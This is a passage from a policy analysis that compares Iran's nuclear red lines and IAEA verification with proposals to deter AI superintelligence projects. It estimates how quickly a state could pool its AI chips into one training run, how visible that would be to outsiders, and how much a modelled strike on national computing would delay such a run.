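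The reason Netanyahu gave for drawing the line at enrichment also applies to AI. Iran could make a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, which nobody could count on finding. Enriching uranium took thousands of centrifuges in big industrial plants, which other countries could see and target. He chose a stage he could watch, some distance from the finished weapon, much as Abecassis prefers a line at chip factories and data centres to one at automated research. But in the same speech, Netanyahu admitted that for more than two years Israeli intelligence had not known about an enrichment plant that Iran was building under a mountain.

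He named no quantity, and others gave different figures. The Carnegie Endowment traced a figure of 240 kg of 20% uranium to unconfirmed reports and thought about 200 kg might be enough, depending on how Iran arranged its centrifuges. JCFA's *Understanding the Current State of the Iranian Nuclear Challenge* (2013) used 225 kg, and the Belfer Center used 250 kg.

The stock Iran held as gas was below all of these figures in February, May and August 2013. The table combines data from JCFA, the Arms Control Association's *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* and Iran Times, which all drew on reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

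| 2013 | 20% uranium produced so far | Converted or otherwise removed | Left as gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 280 kg | 113 kg | 167 kg |
| May | 324 kg | 142 kg | 182 kg |
| August | 373 kg | 187 kg | 186 kg |

By February, Iran had produced more enriched uranium than any version of the limit allowed. Its stockpile stayed below the limit because Iran kept converting the enriched gas into uranium oxide, a solid used in reactor fuel. Centrifuges cannot enrich a solid, so Iran would have had to convert the oxide back into gas before using it for a bomb.

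How much the oxide counted depended on how long Iran would need to convert it back into gas. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a former Israeli intelligence official claimed that Iran could do this within days, which implied that it had already crossed the line. Others thought it would be difficult, especially once Iran had made the oxide into finished fuel. The Forward reported that the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, left the oxide out of its breakout estimates because of the time needed to convert it. Both sides could accept the IAEA's published weights and still disagree about whether Iran had crossed the line. A state close to a limit on chips could start a similar dispute by leasing some of its accelerators to hospitals and insisting that they no longer counted.

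The threat's effect is unclear. Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, suggested that talk of strikes may have deterred Iran from building up its stock. Iran called the conversion a confidence-building measure. Iran Times pointed out that the research reactor already had all the fuel it needed, which makes a purely civilian motive less likely. But the slowdown began in the second half of 2012, possibly before the speech, and Iran was also under heavy sanctions.

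Iran kept enriching at the same rate throughout, so the limit seems to have affected how it used the enriched uranium more than how much it made. It gave up the remaining gas only through diplomacy. Under an interim agreement reached in November 2013, it diluted or converted all 209.1 kg that it held in January 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory*.

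### Two limits in the 2015 deal

The nuclear deal that Iran signed with six world powers in 2015 limited its centrifuges as well as its uranium. The reason is clear from a rough formula for breakout time:

breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ work the centrifuges can do per day

Iran was allowed to keep at most 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67%, and to enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges of its oldest type. The Obama administration estimated that these limits would lengthen breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Neither the stockpile limit nor the centrifuge limit would have been enough alone. Iran could have enriched natural uranium to weapons grade quickly if it had unlimited centrifuges, and a small plant would have been enough if it had unlimited 60% uranium, because that uranium needs little further enrichment.

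This formula has the same structure as the one for a training run. Accelerators correspond to the centrifuges because they set the speed of the work, and a partly trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium because it stores work already done. If the example state had saved a checkpoint after 9 × 10^26 FLOP, its cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 14 more days to reach 10^27. A limit on the chip stock would not restrict that checkpoint, and a run-size limit of 10^27 would permit it.

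The deal weakened after President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Inspectors then lost track of the centrifuges before they lost track of the uranium. Iran shut them out of its centrifuge workshops in February 2021 and removed their surveillance equipment in June 2022. IAEA (2025) concluded that it could never restore its continuous record of how many centrifuges Iran had made. Inspectors could still measure the uranium because they visited Iranian facilities almost every day until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

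That order of events is discouraging for a chip register. Accelerators, like centrifuges, leave the factory one by one, and inspectors who miss a year of production cannot recover the count by visiting later.

### The strikes and the missing uranium

By late 2024, Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. B1TV's *Raport secret*, a Romanian report based on American coverage, describes an IAEA yardstick by which about 42 kg at that level is enough for one bomb if enriched further. Iran had 182 kg in October 2024, or about four bombs' worth. In November it offered to stop adding to the stock, but by 17 May 2025 it had 408.6 kg (Fortune, 2025). That was 133.8 kg more than in the IAEA's February report, an increase of roughly one bomb's worth a month.

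Iran's stockpile exceeded the 2012 limit by several bombs' worth, and the material was much closer to weapons grade. Yet having enough for four bombs had not brought an attack on its enrichment plants, and Iran could not have known from any public threshold that ten bombs' worth would. Attacks on those plants began on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June and that the IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day.

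Israel bombed Iran for 12 days, and the United States hit three nuclear sites on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants. The fate of the uranium is much less clear. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. As solid uranium hexafluoride, this would take up about 130 litres, less than a bathtub holds, though Iran would have to divide it among several containers. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, from late 2025, the stock probably survived.

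The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. An agreement in September to resume inspections collapsed in November. Satellite images then showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the most intense phase of the war lasted until April. In June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) could give no information on the size, composition or location of the stock.

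The IAEA has informed guesses about where the uranium is. In June, IAEA head Rafael Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that it had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In September, The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. That could leave as much as 240 kg, nearly six bombs' worth, unaccounted for.

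The September resolution passed by 23 votes to 3, but Russia and China opposed it and can veto any Security Council action, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). By mid-November, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the newly declared Isfahan plant was, and the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but it had by then gone 17 months without checking Iran's stock.

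Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA blames the attacks for this loss of knowledge. His account is self-serving, since Iran had been restricting inspectors since 2021, but the bombing did end the partial access they still had to the most important sites. The bombing may also encourage concealment. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief said in late November that Iran had built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats.

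Hendrycks and Khoja, writing between the first and second rounds of strikes on Iran, hope that the threat of sabotage will push states towards shared verification. Iran offers some support for this, since it accepted strict inspections in 2015 after years of threats and sanctions, but the strikes themselves pushed it away from verification. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that MAIM aims only to delay a dangerous project for some years, and that the bombing may have done so because Iran cannot turn 60% uranium into weapons-grade material without working centrifuges, though nobody outside Iran can currently confirm that it has none.

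### Where the comparison with chips fails

Uranium enriched to 60% has very few civilian uses, and Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have produced it, so the stock was evidence of Iran's possible aims. A stock of a million accelerators is not evidence of this kind, because banks, hospitals and film studios have good reasons to buy them. A closer match to a chip stock would be the 6,024 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to up to 5%, which is normal for reactor fuel even though most of the unwanted atoms have already been removed. Netanyahu set his red line well above that level. Chips have no equivalent of a 20% or 60% mark at which ordinary use ends and suspicion becomes reasonable.

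The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is also fairly stable. The physics of a chain reaction does not change, so the IAEA can use the same figure for decades, and analysts in 2013 disagreed only over whether it was 200 or 250 kg. No one can give even a rough equivalent for AI. Training a superintelligence might take 10^26 FLOP or 10^30, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed. Iran's 186 kg of gas in August 2013 was probably a little less than one bomb required, but a state with 990,000 H100-equivalents, just under the example limit, might be nowhere near superintelligence or might have had enough chips for years.

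Stored uranium remains a bomb ingredient almost indefinitely, while AI chips wear out within a few years and newer ones outperform them even sooner. A warehouse of ten-year-old chips may be worthless. This helps the deterring state a little, because a hidden stock of chips loses value every year, but both sides also have to keep recalculating the total stock.

Building a bomb uses up the uranium, so a state kept below one bomb's worth cannot build one. Training a model doesn't use up the chips, so even a state with few of them could complete a large run if it trained for long enough, then start another. A cap on chips can therefore only delay a model, not rule it out. The state could also copy each finished model as often as it liked.

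Chips are an easier target than enriched uranium in one respect, because working accelerators have to stay where there is enough power and cooling. A million of them would need about a gigawatt, even if they were as efficient as those in Epoch AI's example network. Iran could put its uranium in a tunnel, so the attackers in 2025 could destroy the centrifuges and still miss it. An attack on the data centres would destroy much of the chip stock and shut down any bank and hospital services running on it. It would miss any chips in storage, and the attacker would then need inspectors to find out how many were left.

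## Turning accelerators already in use into one training run

Analysts could once estimate Iran's breakout time from two quantities that inspectors measured, its enriched uranium and its centrifuges. For a state with a large chip stock, the equivalent estimate depends on how fast it can reassign those chips to a single training run. Nobody appears to have timed this on a national scale. Barnett and Scher's list of open research questions includes a related one, how long a state or company would need to build an AI data centre or reach a given level of capability.

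Companies routinely do parts of a conversion. They move chips between research and serving customers, rent out whole data centres and install new machines by the tens of thousands. Their experience gives rough timings for each step, although a government in a hurry might work faster or make more mistakes.

### How companies divide their computing power

The best figures on how AI companies divide computing between research and training and answering users mostly describe spending, which only roughly tracks the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on answering users. It later estimated that the two shares were roughly equal in 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI derives 2025 figures from press reports of $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for answering users. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s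 IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* works out the split for the first half of 2026 from the company's prospectus.

| Company and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% | about 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34%, including free users |

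Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, which would be only about 7% of its total computing budget.

A developer could therefore do a much larger run by stopping other work. Epoch AI thinks the final run for GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If 60% of those had worked together as efficiently as the GPT-4.5 cluster, they could have repeated that run in 3 to 16 days. This calculation is hypothetical, and OpenAI has not announced such an attempt. But it is consistent with Epoch AI's observation that available computing power has grown relative to the size of training runs, so run sizes could rise again quickly.

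Suppose the example state divides its million H100-equivalents as in the table below. The division loosely follows Epoch AI's global estimates, but the usable shares are guesses, chosen to make 600,000 chips available in total. The last column shows how long a run of 10^27 FLOP would take as the state adds each source to those above it. It assumes 40% utilisation for the cluster alone and 30% for every larger combination.

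| Present use | H100-equivalents | Usable share | Usable chips | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, in the largest cluster | 200,000 | 100% | 200,000 | 145 days |
| Serving AI developers' customers | 200,000 | 75% | 150,000 | 110 days |
| Other firms' work | 400,000 | 50% | 200,000 | 70 days |
| Storage, or awaiting installation | 200,000 | 25% | 50,000 | 64 days |

### Research chips

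The research chips are the easiest to convert. Engineers would save or abandon the experiments on the cluster, load the new model and its training data, and start the run. Nobody would have to move a machine or obtain a court order, so the hardware could presumably be ready within days.

Working out what to train may take longer. A state whose companies run experiments all year could go straight to the final run, but one that had skipped the usual experiments would first need the same research chips, perhaps for months, to catch up on them.

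### Chips that serve customers

A company can routinely move chips from serving customers to training. Anthropic manages its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. But some of the chips running a developer's models are outside its control, because cloud companies use them to serve their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says a developer may be unable to move those chips to research, and estimates that they made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. A government could get around this by ordering the cloud company to move them.

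Memory is the harder problem. A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte at 8 bits per weight, so 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold and run it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the software also stores gradients and a record of recent updates. That comes to 16 terabytes, or at least 200 H100s, not counting memory for the data being processed.

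Those 200 chips have to exchange results constantly. Colossus, the data centre that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, groups its chips into arrays of 512, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. One array could hold a training copy of the trillion-weight model in memory. A data centre designed to answer queries may connect its chips in much smaller groups, and technicians would then have to add switches and cables before the chips could train a large model. If the operator built the site for training and later used it to serve customers, the links may already be there.

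### Chips held by other firms

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of what was operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, and fields such as biology and robotics.

Because ownership is concentrated, a government could reach most of the chips, including those the leading AI developers use, with a handful of orders to cloud companies instead of negotiating with every user. Epoch AI finds that four of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power are major cloud providers, which rent part of it out. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use.

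It is less clear whether the government could legally take over the chips than who owns them. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put certain government orders ahead of others. Courts might have to decide whether that covers evicting a cloud company's customers for two months, possibly after the run had finished. Many of the chips are also in other countries, whose governments may object.

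A large cluster can pass from one AI developer to another by contract, without seizure. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the original Memphis data centre, from another developer. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, 50% more than the example state's largest cluster. The wider arrangement, which includes part of Colossus 2, has been slower. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports a series of deals between May and October, and Tom's Hardware says Anthropic expects full capacity only in December.

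Contracts can also delay a transfer. After an initial period, either side can end the Colossus arrangement on 90 days' notice, which is longer than the 64-day run. Most of Anthropic's other large contracts can't be ended on notice like this. A government could presumably override these terms, but a company acting alone would have to wait or pay.

### Chips in storage

About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were operating, depending on whether installation took two quarters or one. The other 20 to 40% would have been in transit, in warehouses or in unfinished buildings. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and said late that year that it took weeks.

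Colossus provides the best-known timings for installation. xAI brought the first 100,000 H100s online in 122 days from start to finish, according to a post by its owner, Elon Musk, quoted in Fortune (2024). xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says the company was told that the original project would take 24 months, and that it later doubled the number of chips in 92 days. Data Center Frontier reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said setting up the first 100,000 chips took only 19 days. In its own account, Nvidia counts from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training, and some racks may have arrived after training began.

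All these figures come from companies with something to sell, and xAI had presumably ordered its chips before the 122 days began, but the figures still give a useful range. A single site would need 46 days to install the example state's 50,000 usable stored chips at the pace of the 92-day expansion, or about 10 days at Huang's pace.

Either pace assumes a building with enough electricity. Based on Epoch AI's power figures, 50,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 73 megawatts as H100s or about 40 as Nvidia's newer GB200s, before cooling. A state that had filled its data centres might have to remove old chips to make room. Installing the stored chips would shorten the run by only six days, so a state in a hurry might leave them in storage.

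### Making the chips work as one

Software for one maker's chips has to be adapted to run on another's. Forlini reports that Anthropic needed "years of significant investment" to build a system that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Spreading one training run across all of these chips is presumably harder than assigning separate jobs to different ones.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of Anthropic's electrical capacity at the end of 2025. A training run that could use only one maker's chips would have left out roughly half of that capacity. China has a similar problem, since Chinese designers supplied about half of the chips Zakaria counted there.

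Different generations of chip from the same maker are easier to combine. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes Colossus 1 as a single coherent cluster of about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s. In a synchronised run, the faster chips must either take a larger share of the work or wait for the slower ones. Methods such as DiLoCo reduce the time sites spend waiting for each other, but each site still has to hold the model and keep up reasonably well with the others.

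Breakdowns also become more frequent as a run grows. If each chip failed once a year, as Google assumed in its simulation, the 200,000-chip cluster would have a failure every two and a half minutes, and 600,000 chips would have one every 53 seconds. Failures would probably be even more frequent after a hurried conversion, because crews would have had little time to find faulty cables and chips.

These problems are why this estimate assumes 30% utilisation for the converted chips, against 40% for the cluster. Even 30% is near the top of Denain and Wu's range for pretraining, though they were considering Nvidia's H800, which has slower memory and links than the H100. For reinforcement learning they assume 5 to 20%, or less in their appendix. If the state needed 10^27 FLOP of reinforcement learning and achieved 10% utilisation, its 600,000 chips would take 193 days.

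### From 145 days to 64

The calculation for the converted stock is:

600,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.3 = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP per second

10^27 FLOP ÷ 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP per second = 5.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 64 days

If the state waits until every chip is ready, conversion beats the cluster's 145 days only if preparation takes less than about 80 days.

It need not wait, however. It could begin on the cluster at once and add the other chips when they were ready, much as Google expanded a small run from four groups of chips to 16. If the other chips all joined on the last day of preparation, the total time would be:

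total days = 64 + 0.56 × days of preparation

Each day of preparation then adds only about half a day of delay, because the cluster is already training. The table changes one assumption at a time from a baseline of 30 days of preparation. The seven-day case assumes the conversion needs little new wiring, while 120 days is close to the time xAI took to build Colossus.

| Assumption | Total if the state waits for all chips | Total if it starts on the cluster |
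|---|---|---|
| 60% of stock usable, 30% utilisation, 30 days' preparation | 94 days | 81 days |
| Preparation takes 7 days | 71 days | 68 days |
| Preparation takes 120 days | 184 days | 131 days |
| 30% of stock usable | 159 days | 132 days |
| 90% of stock usable | 73 days | 64 days |
| 15% utilisation on the converted stock | 159 days | 132 days |
| 40% utilisation on the converted stock | 78 days | 68 days |

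If the state waits, preparation time matters most. Varying it across its range in the table changes the result by 113 days, compared with 86 for the usable share and 81 for utilisation. If the state starts on its cluster, the three matter about equally, at 63 to 68 days each. Preparation time also has the weakest evidence of the three, because the commercial timings are for new construction and leases, and none are for a government gathering chips from many owners.

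### What outsiders would notice

Redirecting research chips to a single training run might not be visible from outside the company. The same machines would draw power in the same building, and the company's products would keep working. Staff would know that their experiments had stopped, so a rival with an agent inside the company might learn of it. Outsiders might eventually notice fewer research papers or a delayed product, but these signs take time to appear and have many other possible causes.

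Taking chips from customers would be much harder to hide. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic says demand for its models has consistently exceeded the available computing power. A company in that position has little spare capacity. If it lost three-quarters of its serving chips, as the example assumes, users would see slow answers, tight limits or refused requests within hours. A state could soften the effect by moving customers to smaller models, or by taking chips gradually as its serving software became more efficient, but preparation would then take longer.

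Even a visible shortage of chips could have an ordinary commercial cause. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, and thought the most likely cause was growing demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. A government requisition would raise prices in the same way. An intelligence service that treated scarcity as a sign that chips were being moved into one training run would therefore have raised a false alarm in the spring of 2026.

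Seizing other firms' chips would probably leave the clearest evidence, because thousands of companies would lose service at once and some would complain publicly or sue. A secret order to one cloud company would attract less attention, especially if the company told customers it was doing maintenance. Satellites might not reveal the change either. They could have measured the cooling at Colossus 1 before and after it was leased without showing that the chips had a new user.

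Someone watching a site would see deliveries and new electrical equipment if stored chips were moved there, but an ordinary expansion would look the same.

### How much warning each trigger gives

Conversion undermines a run-size trigger because the run finishes sooner than rivals expect. Suppose a rival is watching the largest cluster and does not know that other sites have joined. On day 64, when a fully converted run would finish, the rival would estimate the total at 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half of the 10^27 limit.

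The surprise could also come partway through the run. If the state started on its cluster and added the other chips after 30 days, the run would appear to have 115 days left just before the chips were added, but would then need only 51. A government that had planned to complete its response in the next 90 days would finish more than a month after the run ended.

Lowering the limit to 10^26 FLOP would help less against the converted stock than against a single cluster. The fully converted stock would pass that limit after about six days of training, leaving 58 days before the total reached 10^27, compared with 130 on the cluster. A government that needed 60 days to confirm the crossing and respond would be two days late against the converted stock, though it would have ample time against the cluster. It might gain some time if it noticed the preparation, but preparation alone would not meet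 the condition for a response under a run-size trigger.

A stock trigger comes much earlier. If the example state had doubled its stock to a million H100-equivalents in the past year, it would have crossed a limit of 500,000 at the start of that year. Its rivals would have had that year, plus the time for preparation and the run itself, to respond. Conversion cannot remove this warning, because moving a chip to different work does not change the count.

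But rivals would learn from the chip count only what the state might be able to do. The count would be the same whether the state had no plan for a forbidden run or had already set a date for the conversion. Rivals would need other evidence to tell these cases apart, such as orders to cloud companies or a sudden loss of service, and much of it would appear only once the conversion had begun.

A state's chip count is also only a rough guide to how quickly it could complete the run. A state that could use 90% of its million chips at 40% utilisation would finish in 32 days. A state that could use only 30% of the same number of chips at 15% utilisation would take 257 days, and would do better to train on its largest cluster alone. A stock trigger treats the two states identically, although one could finish eight times as fast. Distinguishing them would require information about networks, software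 and spare electricity, which is harder to collect than a chip count.

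## A model of strikes on American and Chinese computing

Under either trigger, a threat of denial deters only as far as the attack would delay the project, and a state that can gather its chips into one training run can also gather whatever chips survive. In 2026, a researcher built a quantitative model of physical strikes on American and Chinese AI computing and estimated a delay of roughly one to five years. In no scenario did the delay exceed three years if the attack came in the last year before superintelligence.

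Most critics of MAIM ask whether a state would dare to attack. The strike model, which does not represent the views of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, instead addresses how much an attack would achieve, which nobody knew. The two questions are connected, because a government would find it much easier to decide to attack if it could end a rival's project with a single drone than if it had to invade.

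### What goes into the strike model

The calculation uses effective compute, which gives credit for better algorithms as well as for more chips:

effective compute = FLOP performed × efficiency of the algorithms

If a new method halves the FLOP needed to match an older AI model, each chip supplies twice as many effective FLOP. The author sets a target, in effective FLOP, for the system the attacker fears, such as a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. The delay is how much later the defender reaches that target after the strikes than it would have in peace.

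The author uses a forecast by Romeo Dean for growth in the world's computing power. Each country's share, and its distribution among sites, comes from Epoch AI's data on AI clusters and frontier data centres, the largest AI sites. Those data are thin on China, so the author takes China's share from Zakaria's and Corvino's estimates, which imply about 14% of the world total. In the strike model, the author lowers this to 9% by the date of the attack, assuming that China will have lost some of its access to imported, smuggled and rented chips.

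The last input is a model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, people and AI systems use computing power to run experiments that lead to better algorithms. Destroying chips therefore slows the defender both by leaving it with less hardware and by slowing its work on algorithms, but the defender keeps the improvements it has already made.

### Four kinds of attack

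The author varies how much of a country's computing the attacker destroys, whether it also attacks the supply of new chips, and whether the strikes continue.

| Attack | Effect on the defender's computing | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data centres | Loses 50 to 90% of current computing, while new chips arrive on schedule | Very little |
| Chip supply | Keeps its current chips but gets few new ones | At its peak, nearly ten times as long as for data centres alone, but much shorter if the attack comes late |
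| Both at once | Loses most current chips and most new ones | Peak not much longer, but later attacks remain useful |
| Sustained destruction | Loses 90% of current computing, then 90% of whatever it adds each month | Longest |

In the model, a country could lose nine-tenths of its AI chips and still reach superintelligence with only a short delay, because chip production is growing so fast that most of the computing power it will use hasn't been built yet.

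Suppose the example state has a million H100-equivalents and plans to double that number every nine months. A strike then destroys 900,000 of them without interrupting construction.

| Time after the strike | Planned stock | Actual stock | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 1.0 million | 0.1 million | 30 months |
| 9 months | 2.0 million | 1.1 million | 8 months |
| 24 months | 6.3 million | 5.4 million | 2 months |
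| 36 months | 16.0 million | 15.1 million | less than 1 month |

The state regains its original million chips after about eight months. It has still lost the research it would have done in the meantime, so its progress may lag for longer than its chip count.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* offers a rough check with its rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in computing is worth about one to two years. Losing 90% of a chip stock is a tenfold cut, so by this rule a permanent loss would cause a delay of about one to two years. A single strike should cause a shorter delay, because new chips would replace the lost ones.

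Attacks on chip supply have the opposite weakness. They work best years before superintelligence, when the defender has yet to obtain most of the chips it needs, but at that stage there is little evidence that anyone is close to building it. By the time powerful AI systems provide that evidence, the defender has installed most of those chips, so an attacker in a hurry has to strike the data centres as well.

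Sustained destruction does better because each chip matters more to research when few are left. If attacks on the supply chain stopped 90% of production and later strikes destroyed 90% of the rest, only 1% of the planned new chips would survive. The attacker would have to keep fighting for as long as it wanted the delay to last, which would make peace talks much harder.

### Handing the surviving chips to one project

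A defender can offset much of the damage by nationalising its computing. The strike model represents this by giving the leading company 90% of the surviving chips and 90% of all later additions, which it uses only for AI research and development. Before the attack, the company had only part of the country's computing and used 37% of that share to serve customers. In the simulation, this transfer nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centres and chip supply.

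The example state had 200,000 H100-equivalents in its research cluster before the attack. The table shows how many its leading project would have afterwards if the strike hit every kind of site in the same proportion. The last column uses 60%, the usable share assumed earlier for conversion, instead of the author's 90% transfer.

| Share of stock destroyed | Chips left in the country | Project receives 90% | Project receives 60% |
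|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 450,000 | 300,000 |
| 70% | 300,000 | 270,000 | 180,000 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 |

If an attack destroyed half the country's chips, the project could still end up with more than twice as many as it had before. At 30% utilisation, its 450,000 chips would complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 86 days, compared with 145 on the original cluster. The attacker would have to destroy more than 78% of the national stock to leave the project with fewer chips than it had before, or more than 67% if only 60% of the remaining chips were usable.

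Weak attacks can therefore backfire. The author suggests that China might blockade Taiwan to slow American AI but instead frighten Washington into giving its leading laboratory more computing than it would otherwise have had.

This result depends partly on what the state would have done without an attack, because nationalisation cancels the damage only if the attack prompts it. A government could nationalise its chips before any attack, and the author thinks the fears that lead one state to consider strikes would also push the other towards nationalisation. If the example state was going to nationalise 90% of its million chips anyway, its leading project would have had 900,000, and a strike that destroyed half would reduce that to 450,000.

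The simulated transfer also takes place in the same month as the attack, while a real conversion could take several months. Some of that delay matters less if the project uses the chips for many separate experiments instead of one large run.

### A defender that never stops building

In every scenario, the defender tries to keep its construction programme at full pace, whatever the cost. The author recognises that this is a strong assumption. Investors and insurers would probably avoid a building that a foreign power had threatened to bomb, so private construction might stop. The government might well pay instead if it thought the sites were important enough for an enemy to attack.

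The assumption makes strikes look less effective than they might be. If the example state stopped building for a year after losing 90% of its chips, it would need about 20 months to regain its original stock instead of eight. A government might also stop racing altogether, which is the purpose of deterrence. The strike model estimates only what happens when the threat has failed and the defender is determined to continue.

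The results also depend on the assumption that AI systems greatly speed up AI research. If they help less, better algorithms would replace less of the lost computing, and an attack would probably delay the target for longer. Some other assumptions may make attacks look too easy. The simulation keeps most future chips in a few very large sites, but a state that expected an attack could spread them over more sites and train across those sites with methods such as DiLoCo.

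Even with the chips concentrated, the author expects an effective campaign to involve several dozen targets, and calls that estimate conservative. Hitting them all inside a nuclear-armed country would be extremely difficult, and preventing a wider war afterwards might be even harder.

Supporters of MAIM could accept all this and still argue that three years would be valuable if superintelligence might otherwise kill everyone. The author replies that during those years the defender would move its projects into hardened sites under military control and put more effort into capabilities that could defeat its attacker. Neither change would help safety researchers. If the defender still won the race, it would also have much less reason to treat the attacker generously.

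The strike model covers only physical attacks on computing, not whether cyberattacks or economic sanctions could deter a project at lower risk. Its author recommends more research on these milder measures, especially those that leave room for later negotiation. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rival AI projects, and cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres. This makes preparation for the milder measures quite likely, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a president would order missile strikes on dozens of sites.

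### Stokes's report and the Chinese reply

Stokes's report for CNAS considers what governments should do if artificial general intelligence is close or already exists. It divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing the technology, one is on the verge of it, one has it, or both have it. It warns that the phases could blur together if the technology arrives gradually or outsiders can't observe its arrival. A threat to strike when China is "on the cusp" would be hard to apply for the same reasons.

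CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China. It also wants Washington to track the inputs to advanced AI, presumably including chips, alongside the performance of leading systems. Neither recommendation commits the United States to a trigger. Its other recommendations include diplomatic channels with China and preparations to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first.

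At an online event on the day of publication, Stokes said that American agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such extreme measures. He acknowledged that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. The report gives a reason for restraint. It argues that building artificial general intelligence first would not automatically make either state dominant, because that state would still have to turn the technology into wealth or military power, which might prove slow or unworkable. If so, its rival would have more time to respond and less to fear from waiting.

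Global Times called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stressed that both countries have nuclear weapons. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if a country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat. The newspaper editorial suggests how Beijing would describe an attack to its public and to other countries, but it doesn't commit the Chinese government to a response.

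The two sides would dispute which data centres were civilian. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers it plausible that states will target data centres that train or run AI for armed forces, much as they kept lists of airfields and missile silos in the Cold War. It adds that some operations may aim to damage a rival's economy or a particular industry, because the same AI systems have military and commercial uses. An attacker could probably find a military user at almost any large cloud site, and the defender could name hospitals and banks that used the same building.

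Iran's reported strikes on Amazon data centres in 2026 suggest that commercial computing is no longer off limits in war. But they are weak evidence about deterrence of AI projects, because Iran's conflict with the United States is not about superintelligence, and hitting a few foreign cloud sites is a much smaller task than disabling a nuclear power's domestic computing.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which argues that holding back would serve American interests, says that a preventive war with a peer or near-peer would probably be extremely damaging to the United States, even if it had a good chance of winning.

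### Acting on a run-size trigger

A run-size trigger appears to call for the smaller attack, since the offence is one training run by one project. The strike model's author thinks a small attack is more plausible than a large one for the same reason. The attacker could present it as a limited action and immediately offer talks, which would make full retaliation harder to justify.

Destroying one cluster may not stop the run, though. Suppose an attack destroys the example state's cluster on day 115, when the run has used 8 × 10^26 FLOP and has 30 days left, but a copy of the latest checkpoint survives at another site. By the earlier conversion estimate, the state has another 400,000 usable chips, which could finish the remaining 2 × 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days. Even if preparing them took 30 days, the run would end only 20 days later than planned.

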